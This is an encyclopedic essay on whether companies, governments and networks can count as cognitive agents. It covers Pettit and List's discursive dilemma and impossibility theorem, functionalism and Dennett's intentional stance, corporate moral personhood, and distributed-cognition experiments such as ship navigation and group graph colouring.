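# Whether governments, companies and social networks can be treated as cognitive agents

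## What it means to call an institution a cognitive agent

Newspapers, historians and judges regularly describe companies, courts and states as believing, wanting and deciding things. Some products sold in California carry a warning about chemicals "known to the State of California" to cause cancer. Philosophers who study group agency ask whether such descriptions can be literally true, and what an institution would have to be like for them to be true.

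In arguing against group minds, the philosopher Robert Rupert uses the example "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". This sentence might be true because the people at Microsoft have that intention themselves. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton held a view of this kind, now known as summativism. In a passage quoted in *Shaping the Institutional Mind* (2025), he wrote that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws if all or most industrial workers are. This view suits a social class better than a company. Most Microsoft employees work on other things and may have no intentions about operating systems, but the sentence could still be true if the board has approved the project and engineers are working on it. Its truth may therefore depend on what the company's procedures have produced, or on some state of the company that plays the same role as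 an intention does in a person.

Or the sentence may be strictly false and merely a convenient way of talking, a view philosophers call fictionalism. *Shaping the Institutional Mind* points out that fictionalists still have to explain why economists, courts and political scientists find these supposedly false sentences so useful.

### Institutions, agents and group agents

An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules through which people act, such as a court, a company or a state. The sociologist Jonathan Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, similarly describes positions, roles, norms and values that organise fairly stable patterns of activity. This sense of the word excludes single conventions, such as driving on the left, because they are too simple, and whole societies, which are too large because they supply their own members,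 language and economy. Many writers also count capitalism and the English language as institutions, but few would suppose that English has intentions. The serious candidates for agency are organisations, which have offices and rules for reaching decisions.

An agent has goals, represents how things are, and acts on those representations to reach its goals. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates this with a sunflower and a robot. The sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it copes with only one kind of change, and Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent. The robot scans a table for fallen bottles and cups, registers the size, shape and distance of each, and adjusts its movements to stand them upright. Bad lighting may mislead it, and it may knock a glass off the edge, but Pettit counts it as an agent because in normal conditions it forms roughly accurate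 representations and acts on them effectively.

A cognitive agent is one whose behaviour depends on processing information, for example by perceiving, remembering or reasoning. Authors disagree about how demanding the standard for cognition should be, and this accounts for part of the dispute over institutions. The table robot meets a low standard. It fails if cognition requires reasoning from one proposition to another, and falls even further short if cognition requires consciousness.

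A group agent is a group that is itself an agent, in addition to its members. Much of what people do in groups does not make the group an agent. The American philosopher John Searle, in a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, imagines people scattered about a park who run to a shelter when rain begins. They are a crowd, each running for his own reasons. If a dance company made the same movements as a performance, the dancers would be acting together. In another of Searle's examples, which fits markets, business graduates who all believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand set out to get rich and thereby benefit humanity. They are not cooperating, even though each intends to do his part.

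Two people carrying a table together are cooperating. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains such cooperation through individual intentions: each person intends that they move the table together and that their detailed plans fit. If one is heading for the garden and the other for the hall, they do not yet share an intention to move the table. On his account, the carriers have shared agency because they act together on matching intentions, and the pair need not be a further agent. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) limits this account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it covers a duet but not an orchestra under a conductor. Margaret Gilbert, another theorist of joint action, thinks personal intentions are not enough. If two people are walking together and one strides ahead, the other may rebuke him, and Gilbert traces this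 to a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her among those who hold, in some form, that collectives are themselves agents.

Pettit uses a beach rescue to distinguish shared agency from group agency. Strangers on a beach form a human chain and save a child in danger in the water. Pettit says nothing about the group settles what it would have done had there been a life raft, or had the child been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan those individuals might have come up with. A company, church or club has procedures for working out what to do as circumstances change, and these continue when its staff are replaced. So there is a fact, if a somewhat vague one, about how it would respond to cases it has never met. By this test, a lifeguard club at the same beach would be a group agent, even if its members formed the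 identical chain.

Members of a group agent also need not share its goals, whereas people who carry a table together are all committed to moving it. A graduate student whose grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race may not care about the race. Pettit requires only that members knowingly play their parts and accept that others play theirs. They may do so unwillingly, as when a worker takes a job because the alternative is starvation. This condition still separates companies from ant colonies, whose members, he holds, act more or less mechanically.

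### Five claims that often run together

Someone who says that a company has a mind of its own may mean any of the following.

- Describing the group as an agent is useful, for predicting it or for dealing with it.
- The group really is an agent, with representations and goals that belong to it.
- The group thinks: it takes in information, stores it and reasons with it.
- The group is conscious, so that there is something it is like to be that group.
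- The group is a person in law, able to own property and stand trial, or a person in morals, open to blame and perhaps owed respect.

None of these follows from the others, and an institution can even have one kind of personhood without the other. A registered shell company that does nothing is a legal person but hardly an agent. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, says that even God could not send the International Monetary Fund to hell, or make sense of its deserving to suffer as a collective.

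In the American case *United States v. Bank of New England*, the court attributed knowledge to a bank that no single employee had. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer cashed several cheques that were each below this amount but together exceeded it. *Shaping the Institutional Mind* reports that the tellers knew of the cheques and their supervisor knew the rule, but no one knew both, so the employees were acquitted. The court still convicted the bank, on the ground that a corporation has the collective knowledge of its staff. It also attributed to the bank the conclusion that followed from these separate pieces of knowledge, which no employee had drawn.

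The bank was a legal person, and attributing knowledge to it was useful, since most banks now run software that adds up a customer's deposits. Whether the bank thought is a separate question. Nobody had put the two pieces of information together, and apparently no procedure had either, so the report was never filed. The verdict is better evidence of what the law may require of a bank than of reasoning inside one, and it did not depend on the bank being conscious. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 described a similar failure when it wrote that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". An institution can hold information, as a filing cabinet does, without being able to act on it, and only the ability to act on it resembles belief.

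### Functionalism and the intentional stance

Most arguments for group agents rest on one or both of two ideas from the philosophy of mind. One is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may fill that role in humans, but a different physical state could fill it in a Martian made of silicon, who would then also be in pain. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the idea that different physical states can fill the same mental role.

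The role of one mental state depends on others. The belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, used this dependence to define mental states. He takes the generalisations that link mental states to causes, to behaviour and to one another, replaces each mental word with a variable, and states that something fills each place. For pain, the result is that there are states x, y, z and w such that injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, along with wincing or moaning. A creature is in pain if it has a state that fills the place of x in such a set. The definition contains no mental words and does not mention brains.

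To have even one intention, Microsoft would therefore need a connected set of states, some working as beliefs and others as desires, that respond to evidence and to each other. Pettit requires such a set. His book with Christian List, *Group Agency* (2011), rests on what Pauer-Studer (2014) calls a functionalist account of agency, on which an agent has a method for turning representations and motivations into actions. Bratman extends the approach to large organisations. In his view, if a medical supplier's procedures produce a decision to supply a customer, and that decision functions in the ways characteristic of an intention, it is the supplier's intention.

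Under functionalism, institutions can qualify as cognitive agents, but how many do depends on which roles are used to define mental states. Analytic functionalists take these roles from common sense, where an intention is roughly what settles a course of action and guides the steps towards it. A company's approved project fits that description well. Psychofunctionalists take the roles from experimental psychology, and the more human detail they include, the less likely it is that any company has matching states.

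Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, from its design, as people do with an alarm clock, or from the assumption that it is rational. To take the third approach, which he calls the intentional stance, one works out what beliefs the thing ought to have, "given its place in the world and its purpose", as Dennett puts it in a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. One then works out its desires in the same way, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. A competitor trying to guess Microsoft's next product does something very like this, and doesn't need to know who sits on which committee. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour this method usefully predicts an intentional system. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he counts some computers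 as intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious.

An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it applies to too many things. For example, a lectern could be said to want to stay where it is. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett answers that something is a believer if we need the stance to make many reliable predictions about its behaviour, and physics predicts lecterns perfectly well. Thermostats are harder to rule out, and Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests checking whether a goal unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing distinctive in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different sensations. A physiologist may find no feature that all these episodes share and other behaviour lacks, but they share the goal of getting food. By Bennett's condition, a company is a better candidate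 if its hiring, purchasing and lobbying make sense together only in light of a company goal.

Some critics deny that even large organisations qualify as agents. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) considers whether group agency is real or a fiction. In related work, he argues that ascribing agency to groups does not help to predict or explain what they do, because List and Pettit underrate how members act strategically towards one another. Judging agency by predictability can also lead to a different conclusion from judging it by internal workings. If an owner controls everything a firm does, the firm may be easy to predict as a rational agent, but a functionalist who looked inside would find that the owner's beliefs and plans produced its behaviour.

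### From fictional persons to moral persons

The legal side of the question is much older. Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254, relied on phrases in Justinian's *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law, to hold that church bodies could own property as persons. Such a body was called a *persona ficta*, where *ficta* can mean either "feigned" or "made". On the first reading, only human beings are really persons and the law pretends there is one more; on the second, the body is a real person that people made. Later lawyers fought over how this affected a group's power in relation to the state, because a fictional person owes its existence to the state, whereas a group that is real in its own right can bargain with it. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), likened a whole commonwealth to an individual human being.

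In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French carried the argument into ethics. A newspaper columnist had blamed Gulf Oil for the energy crisis, and French defended such blame as proper, arguing that corporations can be full moral persons. He pointed to what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, the offices and rules that turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the company. Pettit notes that this broadly corresponds to the organisational structure he and List require of a group agent. According to notes from Youngstown State University, Danley, an early critic of French, replied that the fictional person is a legal distinction and not a moral one, and that corporations cannot intend anything. French's structure explains how a decision can belong to a company, but it is less clear that it also makes the company a person with rights.

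### The positions

Those who hold that institutions are agents argue in three main ways. Some start from collective judgement, especially the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions leave a group with inconsistent views. Others point to tasks, such as navigating a ship, in which the thinking is spread over several people and their instruments. A third group finds the same organisation in cells, animals and societies, and concludes that agency occurs at each of these scales. Individualists answer that only people think and act, and that any true claim about group minds can be restated as a claim about people. Some philosophers take a middle position, holding that an institution is part of how people think, as a notebook may be, but has no mind of its own.

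Unlike all of these accounts, *Shaping the Institutional Mind* considers how attributing knowledge or intentions to an institution affects it. A man who tells a friend that he intends to go to the gym makes a commitment that the friend will hold him to. Courts have a comparable effect when they attribute knowledge to banks, and the banks become more like agents as a result. This would explain why such descriptions are useful even when they began as fictions, though it leaves open when a bank has changed enough for them to be true.

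The main disagreements are about whether the members' attitudes determine what the group decides, and where an institution ends, given that contractors, customers and software do part of its work. It is also disputed which institutions qualify as agents, whether looser networks do, and whether any of them could be conscious, as some philosophers have argued of the United States. Another open question is whether researchers who study how well groups solve problems would learn anything more by calling those groups agents.

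## The case from collective judgement

Three workers own the company that employs them. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. All three agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them could bear the loss of pay, and that otherwise they should not. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines them holding these views:

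| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, since each rejects one of the premises and therefore rejects the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, and together the premises imply that the workers should make the sacrifice, which all three oppose. If the group adopts the majority view on every question, its judgements contradict one another.

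The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described this problem as it arises in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable, even though a majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that bases its decisions on reasons.

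The questions can come up at different times. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Even if every member's own budget balances, the majority may vote for more spending and leave the party with a programme it can't pay for. Any group that keeps a record of its decisions will eventually face a question that its earlier answers have settled.

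### The theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether a different method of combining judgements would avoid the trouble. They considered any rule that takes the members' yes-or-no judgements on a set of connected propositions and produces a set of judgements for the group. The propositions include at least P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". One would like such a rule to meet four conditions:

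- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of views the members might hold, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- **Collective rationality.** The group accepts each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which set of views.
- **Systematicity.** Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

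List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all four. For a group of three, the proof needs only one set of votes:

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Universal domain requires the rule to produce an answer for these votes. P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters, but a different pair each time. Anonymity makes the identity of the supporters irrelevant, and systematicity requires the rule to treat equally supported propositions the same way. So the group must accept all three or reject all three.

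Suppose the group accepts P, Q and "not both". Since it accepts P and Q, it must also accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". Suppose instead that it rejects all three. Since it must accept each proposition or its negation, rejecting "not both" means accepting "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has rejected P. In both cases, the group's judgements violate collective rationality.

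The proof also covers rules other than majority voting, since rules that require only one vote or unanimity fail on the same table. The result extends to larger groups too. If the number of members is odd, we can add people in pairs, with one person accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither, so that the three propositions still receive equal numbers of votes. If the number is even, half the members can accept "P and Q" while the other half deny it. The rule must then accept both or reject both, although the group has to accept exactly one.

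Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A court, for example, has good reason to treat the question of liability differently from the findings on which liability rests. However, Pettit reports that later theorems extend the problem to roughly any procedure that settles each question from the members' views on that question alone. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions do not naturally describe how groups form judgements. This objection matters more for how often real groups face the dilemma than for the theorem, which List and Pettit use to show that a group must give up at least one condition to stay rational whatever its members think.

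### Ways out

Groups do reach consistent decisions, so they must relax at least one condition. A group can relax universal domain if its members' views are similar enough that the members could be lined up with, on every proposition, everyone who says yes at one end and everyone who says no at the other. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgements match that person's and are consistent because that person's are. Discussion may bring members closer to this arrangement, but it isn't guaranteed to. The three workers cannot be lined up this way, because whoever stands in the middle would be the only one to reject one of the premises.

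Giving up anonymity means giving some members more say than others. If one worker's views become the group's, the group is as consistent as that worker. A milder arrangement gives someone the power to step in only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think company directors implicitly have this sort of authority, subject to a shareholder revolt.

A group can also stay consistent by leaving some propositions undecided. If there are k propositions, counting each together with its negation as one, and the group accepts only those supported by more than (k−1)/k of its members, the accepted propositions are always consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted proposition, and there are at most k of these, so at least one member accepts them all. Since that member is consistent, the accepted propositions are too. With three propositions, support must exceed two-thirds, and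 P, Q and "not both" each have exactly two-thirds in the proof. With ten, it must exceed nine-tenths. List and Pettit describe a group that needs such broad agreement before it acts as being in "a state of suspended animation", since it will often do nothing.

Most of the other methods drop systematicity. In a premise-based procedure, the members vote on the premises and the group accepts whatever follows from the results. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on what to do, which avoids contradiction as long as the group takes no view on the premises. But the group then has no agreed reasons for its decision.

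Later work on combining judgements added distance-based procedures, in which the group adopts the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest total changes to its members' individual answers. If the workers accept all three premises and the sacrifice, each has to change two answers, for a total of six. If they adopt worker A's answers, B and C change two each, for a total of four. Adopting B's or C's answers also takes four changes, and every other consistent set takes five or six. A further rule has to break the tie by choosing which premise to reject, but all three tied sets reject the sacrifice.

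The same votes therefore commit the group to quite different things:

| Procedure | The group's view of the premises | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Accepts all three | No, which contradicts the premises |
| Premise-based | Accepts all three | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | None | No |
| Distance-based | Accepts two, with a tie-break to choose them | No |
| More than three-quarters (here, all three workers) | None | No |
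| Worker A decides | Accepts danger and bearable loss, rejects the guard | No |

Whether the company buys the guard depends on a procedure that the workers may have adopted years earlier for other reasons. An observer who knew every vote but not the procedure could not tell what the group had decided.

The premise-based procedure seems the most natural because people usually reason from premises to conclusions, but members may disagree about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is certain that the pay cut would be a mistake can reason backwards and infer that the danger is less serious, the guard less effective or the loss less bearable than the majority thinks. Courts can use legal doctrine to decide which questions come first, but a political party usually has nothing comparable.

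Pettit suggests a more flexible method that he calls the straw-vote procedure. Members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If it fits, they adopt it provisionally. If it doesn't, they pick out the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to overturn, whether an old vote or the new one. They may also have a committee do the checking. If nobody will give way, the members have failed as "a purported group" and may have to disband.

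### From consistent judgements to an agent

Inconsistent majorities don't matter in a crowd, but Pettit argues that they do in a group with a purpose. Such a group needs judgements about its opportunities and the best means of using them, and these accumulate over time. If they conflict, the actions based on them will work against each other, and members and outsiders will stop taking the group seriously. The group can't restore consistency by dropping an old commitment whenever a new vote goes the other way, since nobody could then rely on anything it said. So it has to let past judgements settle at least some new questions, even when most members would now vote differently. Pettit calls this collectivising reason, because the members hold the group's judgements, as well as their own, to standards of consistency.

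He uses this to answer summativism, Quinton's view that a group's attitudes are those of all or most of its members. Under the premise-based procedure, the workers' company judges that it should give up the pay rise, though no worker agrees. Likewise, once the workers have voted on the premises, the chair can announce that the company intends to buy the guard before any worker intends to help buy it. The workers form those intentions afterwards, because the company has decided. Accounts of shared agency such as Bratman's start with matching intentions in the individuals, which the workers don't have when the company forms its intention.

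Pettit denies that this involves anything mysterious. An exact copy of the workers, including their views on every question and their willingness to follow the procedure, would also reproduce the company's judgements. The group's attitudes therefore supervene on facts about the members, meaning that the attitudes cannot differ unless those facts do. He and List later described this dependence more exactly. Given the procedure, the members' judgements on all the connected propositions together determine what the group judges about any one of them, but their judgements on that proposition alone generally do not.

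In a second trio, all the workers think the guard is effective and the loss bearable, but the danger trivial. Like the first trio, they unanimously reject the sacrifice. Under the premise-based procedure, the first company buys the guard and the second does not. Since both trios vote the same way on the sacrifice, those votes cannot determine whether a company buys the guard.

List and Pettit call a group autonomous in this sense. The word can suggest more than they mean, since the members can still change the procedure, overturn a decision or leave. Pettit adds that members who use something like the straw-vote procedure have to choose how to resolve an inconsistency. In the case of P, Q and "not both", they can restore consistency by giving up any one of the three, and their votes don't settle which. They have to construct the group's voice, as he puts it, rather than take it ready-made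 from a majority vote or a dictator.

Pettit's case rests more on how a group behaves over time than on a single surprising decision, which would not be enough to make the company an agent. Card players also follow rules that produce results none of them wanted, and nobody thinks the game has a mind. On his account, an agent must act on its beliefs to reach its goals and keep those beliefs roughly in order. It tends to drop a belief when it meets evidence against it. If it believes P, and believes that Q is true if P is true, it comes to believe Q or gives up one of the other two beliefs. It needs to do this only within reasonable limits and in favourable conditions.

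A group that collectivises reason can meet these standards, and Pettit sees no good ground for saying that it only appears to be an agent. It is not made of anything inherently mental, but the same is true of a brain. Its judgements come from its own procedures, not from someone operating it by remote control. Its states have definite meanings, which come from the words its members use to state them. He also denies that treating both a company and its workers as agents counts the same thing twice. The company could not exist without its workers, he argues, but it forms attitudes that may differ sharply from theirs.

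Only this last reply depends on the discursive dilemma. A club whose members' views can always be ordered from left to right will have consistent judgements, act on them and meet Pettit's standards for agency, even though the club always agrees with its middle member. A claim about the club's agency would be much easier to restate as a claim about that person. The dilemma therefore matters most for showing that some group agents are distinct from their members, and how much it shows depends on how often groups actually overrule their members. It also depends on members voting sincerely on the premises, and those who care about the outcome have reason not to.

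Pettit concedes that such agents are limited. They have no senses or memory of their own, so they rely on what their members see and remember. They make yes-or-no judgements, whereas people have degrees of confidence, and they have views only on matters related to their purposes. He still calls them persons, though "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

### Telling a group agent from a pretender

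Pettit's test for telling a group agent from a group that merely resembles one is that others must be able to hold the group to what it has said, and the group must be able to respond by revising its position, justifying it or offering a credible excuse. He calls such an agent "conversable". Opinion polls may show that the public wants lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else, but nobody can fairly accuse the public of inconsistency, because each person polled may have a coherent view and no one has the job of reconciling the totals. If a political party adopted the same three positions, its opponents would demand an explanation and its supporters would expect one. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* argues that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable.

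In one respect, groups can commit themselves more firmly than people can. Someone who says he intends to move house and then doesn't can claim that he misread his own mind or that he has since changed it. Pettit points out that a group can't use the first excuse, because the announcement by its authorised spokesperson is what makes the intention the group's. The group can also rule out the second excuse by making a pledge, if it values being trusted enough. It can pledge its intentions in this way but not its beliefs, which have to follow the evidence.

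A company board might vote in January to pay a dividend, in March to build a factory, and in June not to borrow, although the company does not have enough cash for both the dividend and the factory. If the finance director points this out and the board then postpones the factory, it meets Pettit's test. The board need not notice the problem itself, because the finance director's warning is part of how the company keeps its judgements consistent. The agent is better described as the company than as the board, because the board's decisions bind managers and staff who never voted on them, and those decisions remain in force when the directors retire.

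A board that approves whatever a controlling shareholder sends it may explain its decisions as fluently as one that reasons for itself, though the reasoning is the shareholder's. Pettit allows that where one person speaks for everybody, the agent may be that person, with the others at his disposal. So we have to judge how a group arrives at its answers as well as how good they are.

A government cabinet is harder to classify. In Britain and countries with similar systems, ministers by convention publicly defend decisions they opposed in private, so the cabinet can have a policy that several of its members think mistaken. If the finance ministry also checks each department's plans against the total budget and sends back those that don't fit, the cabinet has both positions of its own and a way to keep them consistent. The case for treating it as an agent is weak if every minister gets a favourite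 programme approved, nobody adds up the cost, and ministers then contradict one another in the press. Such a cabinet is more like the public in the opinion poll, even if it meets often.

Most cabinets will fall somewhere between these two, and a single cabinet may be consistent about its budget but chaotic about foreign policy. After an election, a new cabinet can abandon its predecessor's tax policy without contradicting itself, but it can't disown the national debt by saying that other people took out the loans. Such commitments seem to belong to the state, and a cabinet speaks for the state only while it holds office.

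### Interpreting organisations from outside and inside

List and Pettit start from how a group forms its judgements, whereas the American philosopher Deborah Tollefsen starts from how the people who deal with a group explain its actions. Customers, competitors and courts do this by attributing beliefs and aims to organisations, with considerable success. Tollefsen argues that these explanations would not work unless organisations were largely rational and had a point of view from which their actions made sense. If having beliefs and aims is just a matter of being interpretable in this way, then many organisations have them.

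The last step, from useful descriptions of companies to the claim that they have real beliefs, relies on a general theory of mind called interpretivism. Byrne's *Interpretivism* attributes to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson the "bold conjecture" that there is no gap between what someone believes and what we would say they believe, using our best judgement. It illustrates this with an ideal interpreter, an idealised human who can discover exactly what a person believes and desires. Anyone who thinks a person could have beliefs that even this interpreter would miss will reject the theory, and the last step with it.

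Tollefsen's argument does not depend on a voting paradox, so it also applies to organisations that rarely vote. Pettit calls her approach broadly congenial to his own. However, her argument is more vulnerable to the objection that a convincing interpretation may be false. For example, it may be convincing but wrong to interpret a company as an agent if its controlling shareholder runs it or its policies fit together by luck.

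Corver's *Explaining collective agency* (2025) proposes a change to interpretivism that would help with such cases. Many interpretivists treat an organisation as a black box. People interpret one another without looking at brains, and on this view they can interpret a company without looking at its committees. Corver argues that interpreters have to look inside the organisation, and that their main evidence about what a company believes or intends should be the beliefs and intentions of the members who take part in its internal processes. He calls this internalist corporate interpretivism and presents it as a defence of collective agency.

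The workers' company shows what such evidence would have to include. An outsider who watched the company buy the guard would correctly conclude that it thought the guard worth the money, but would probably also conclude that the workers wanted the guard. An investigator who asked the three workers only about the pay rise would hear each of them refuse to give it up, and might decide that the guard had been bought by mistake. To interpret the company correctly, the investigator would also have to ask what each worker thought about the danger, the guard and the loss of pay, and how they had agreed to turn those opinions into a decision.

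## The case from thinking divided among people and tools

The three workers in Pettit's example all answer the same questions, and the company combines their answers. Most organisations divide the work differently. One person measures something, another writes it down and a third calculates with it, and perhaps only the third considers the question that the group is answering. Researchers call this distributed cognition. Some think it makes a better case for group minds than voting does, because it looks more like how the parts of a brain work together.

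### Fixing a ship's position

The best-known example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied a navigation team on a US Navy ship in the 1980s. Blomberg describes the team's routine in a review of *Macrocognition*, a book by the philosopher Bryce Huebner. Near land, the crew had to plot the ship's position on a chart every few minutes, and about five people shared the job. Slightly simplified, it went like this:

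1. Two bearing takers each point a telescopic sight at a different landmark and read off its direction from the ship.
2. They report the two bearings over a telephone circuit.
3. A bearing recorder writes them in a log.
4. The plotter, standing next to the recorder, draws a line on the chart for each bearing.
5. The ship is where the lines cross.

If a lighthouse is due north of the ship, the ship is somewhere on the line running due south from the lighthouse. If a church tower is due east, the ship is also on the line running due west from the tower, so it must be at the one point where the lines cross. Neither bearing taker can work out the position from one bearing, and the plotter needs bearings from both of them.

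Hutchins described this as a computation. Information about where the ship is relative to the landmarks passes from the sights to the telephone, the log and the chart, and changes form at each stage. Each change is "a trivial task for the person who performs it", but in the right order the changes produce the ship's position. In a later book, *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he called the team a cognitive system and argued that cognitive scientists had mistaken the properties of such systems for those of individual minds.

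Huebner writes that no individual crew member represents the ship's location. This seems too strong, because the plotter can see from the crossed lines where the ship is, even though the plotter couldn't have found the position alone. So the team computes something together, but showing that the team thinks requires a further argument.

### One capacity at a time

In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) offer such an argument. They take particular capacities that psychologists already study in individuals, such as memory and problem solving, and ask whether groups have them too, without trying to say what all thinking has in common. If a group can remember, it has at least one cognitive capacity, even if it lacks others. They think groups probably lack consciousness, for example.

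Their argument adapts an idea that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's disease who looks things up in a notebook where other people would rely on memory. They argued that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head. This is called the parity principle. Theiner and his co-authors apply it to groups in a passage that Ludwig quotes in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* They say that a group is carrying out a cognitive process if it tackles a task by a process that we would accept as cognitive in a single head.

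The social version goes further than Clark and Chalmers's original because in it the group remembers. Clark and Chalmers add a notebook to Otto's mind, but Otto is still the one who remembers.

To keep the claim from becoming trivial, Theiner and colleagues require that the group's ability depend on how its members are organised. Ten clerks who process ten times as many credit card applications as one don't meet this requirement, because their output is just the sum of their individual work. The members should also play different roles, and their organisation should help explain what the group does. Theiner and colleagues call anyone who still rules out group cognition in principle a "demergentist", who has to explain why thinking should occur only at the level of the individual.

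### What the experiments found

One of their examples is the paths people wear across lawns. Each walker flattens the grass a little, which makes the route more attractive to the next. In *Group Path Formation*, Goldstone, Jones and Roberts (2004) built a virtual version for 59 students in eight groups. The students travelled between three or four cities on a map, earning points for each arrival and losing points for each square they crossed. They lost fewer points on squares that other people had crossed often, especially recently.

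Mathematicians call the shortest network that connects a set of points a minimal Steiner tree. If three cities are each one kilometre from the other two, direct paths between them add up to three kilometres. Three paths that meet in the middle add up to about 1.73 kilometres, although each journey is then about 15 per cent longer. The students only wanted easy journeys, but their trails bent away from the straight lines and towards the minimal tree, though they never reached it.

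Theiner and his co-authors say that the group approximately solves a hard problem that none of its members knows about. But the problem is hard only when there are many points, because the computation required grows exponentially with their number. With three or four points, there is little to work out. Goldstone and colleagues also point out that a soap film stretched over a wire frame forms a minimal tree, so something can form one without thinking.

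The Active Walker model, a simple model of pedestrians, also produces trails between the two extremes. At each step, its walkers compromise between heading for their destination and heading for well-trodden ground. Goldstone and Roberts (2006), in *Self-organized trail systems in groups of humans*, found that it predicted roughly where people stepped. To improve the fit, they had to change how the model measured distance and make walkers more sensitive to the effort of travel near their destination. They never had to assume that anyone, or the group, had the whole network in mind. Ludwig objects that the walkers aren't solving a problem, since nobody is trying to.

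In the second case, people do have a problem to solve. Kearns, Suri and Montfort, in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, recruited 55 students for two sessions in January 2006. In each trial, 38 people each controlled one point in a network and tried to give it a different colour from every point linked to it. They couldn't talk, and usually saw only their neighbours' colours. The researchers gave them the minimum number of colours needed for a solution. The groups solved 31 of 38 trials within the five-minute limit, half of them in 44 seconds or less.

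The simplest network was a ring with two colours, where the only solutions are the two ways of alternating them. If neighbouring stretches of the ring follow different patterns, two neighbours clash where the stretches meet. When one of them switches, the clash usually just moves along the ring. Adding links across the ring shortens the distance clashes have to travel. The researchers also tested a ring with two highly connected "leaders", and networks grown by preferential attachment, in which new points tend to link to points that already have many links.

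| Network | Colours | Trials solved | Average time for people (seconds) | Average colour changes by a simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Ring with leaders | 2 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per new point | 3 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
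| Preferential attachment, 3 links per new point | 4 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

The times count each failure as 300 seconds. Extra links made each person's task harder, since there were more neighbours to avoid, but made the group faster. Theiner and his co-authors conclude that a group's ability doesn't follow in any simple way from its members' abilities. If it did, they argue, giving the members more information should help the group.

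On the rings, seeing the whole network helped students settle quickly on one of the two patterns. On the preferential attachment networks, the groups failed all four trials in which they saw the whole network, but solved six of the eight in which they didn't. More information can therefore help or hurt a group, depending on how its members are connected.

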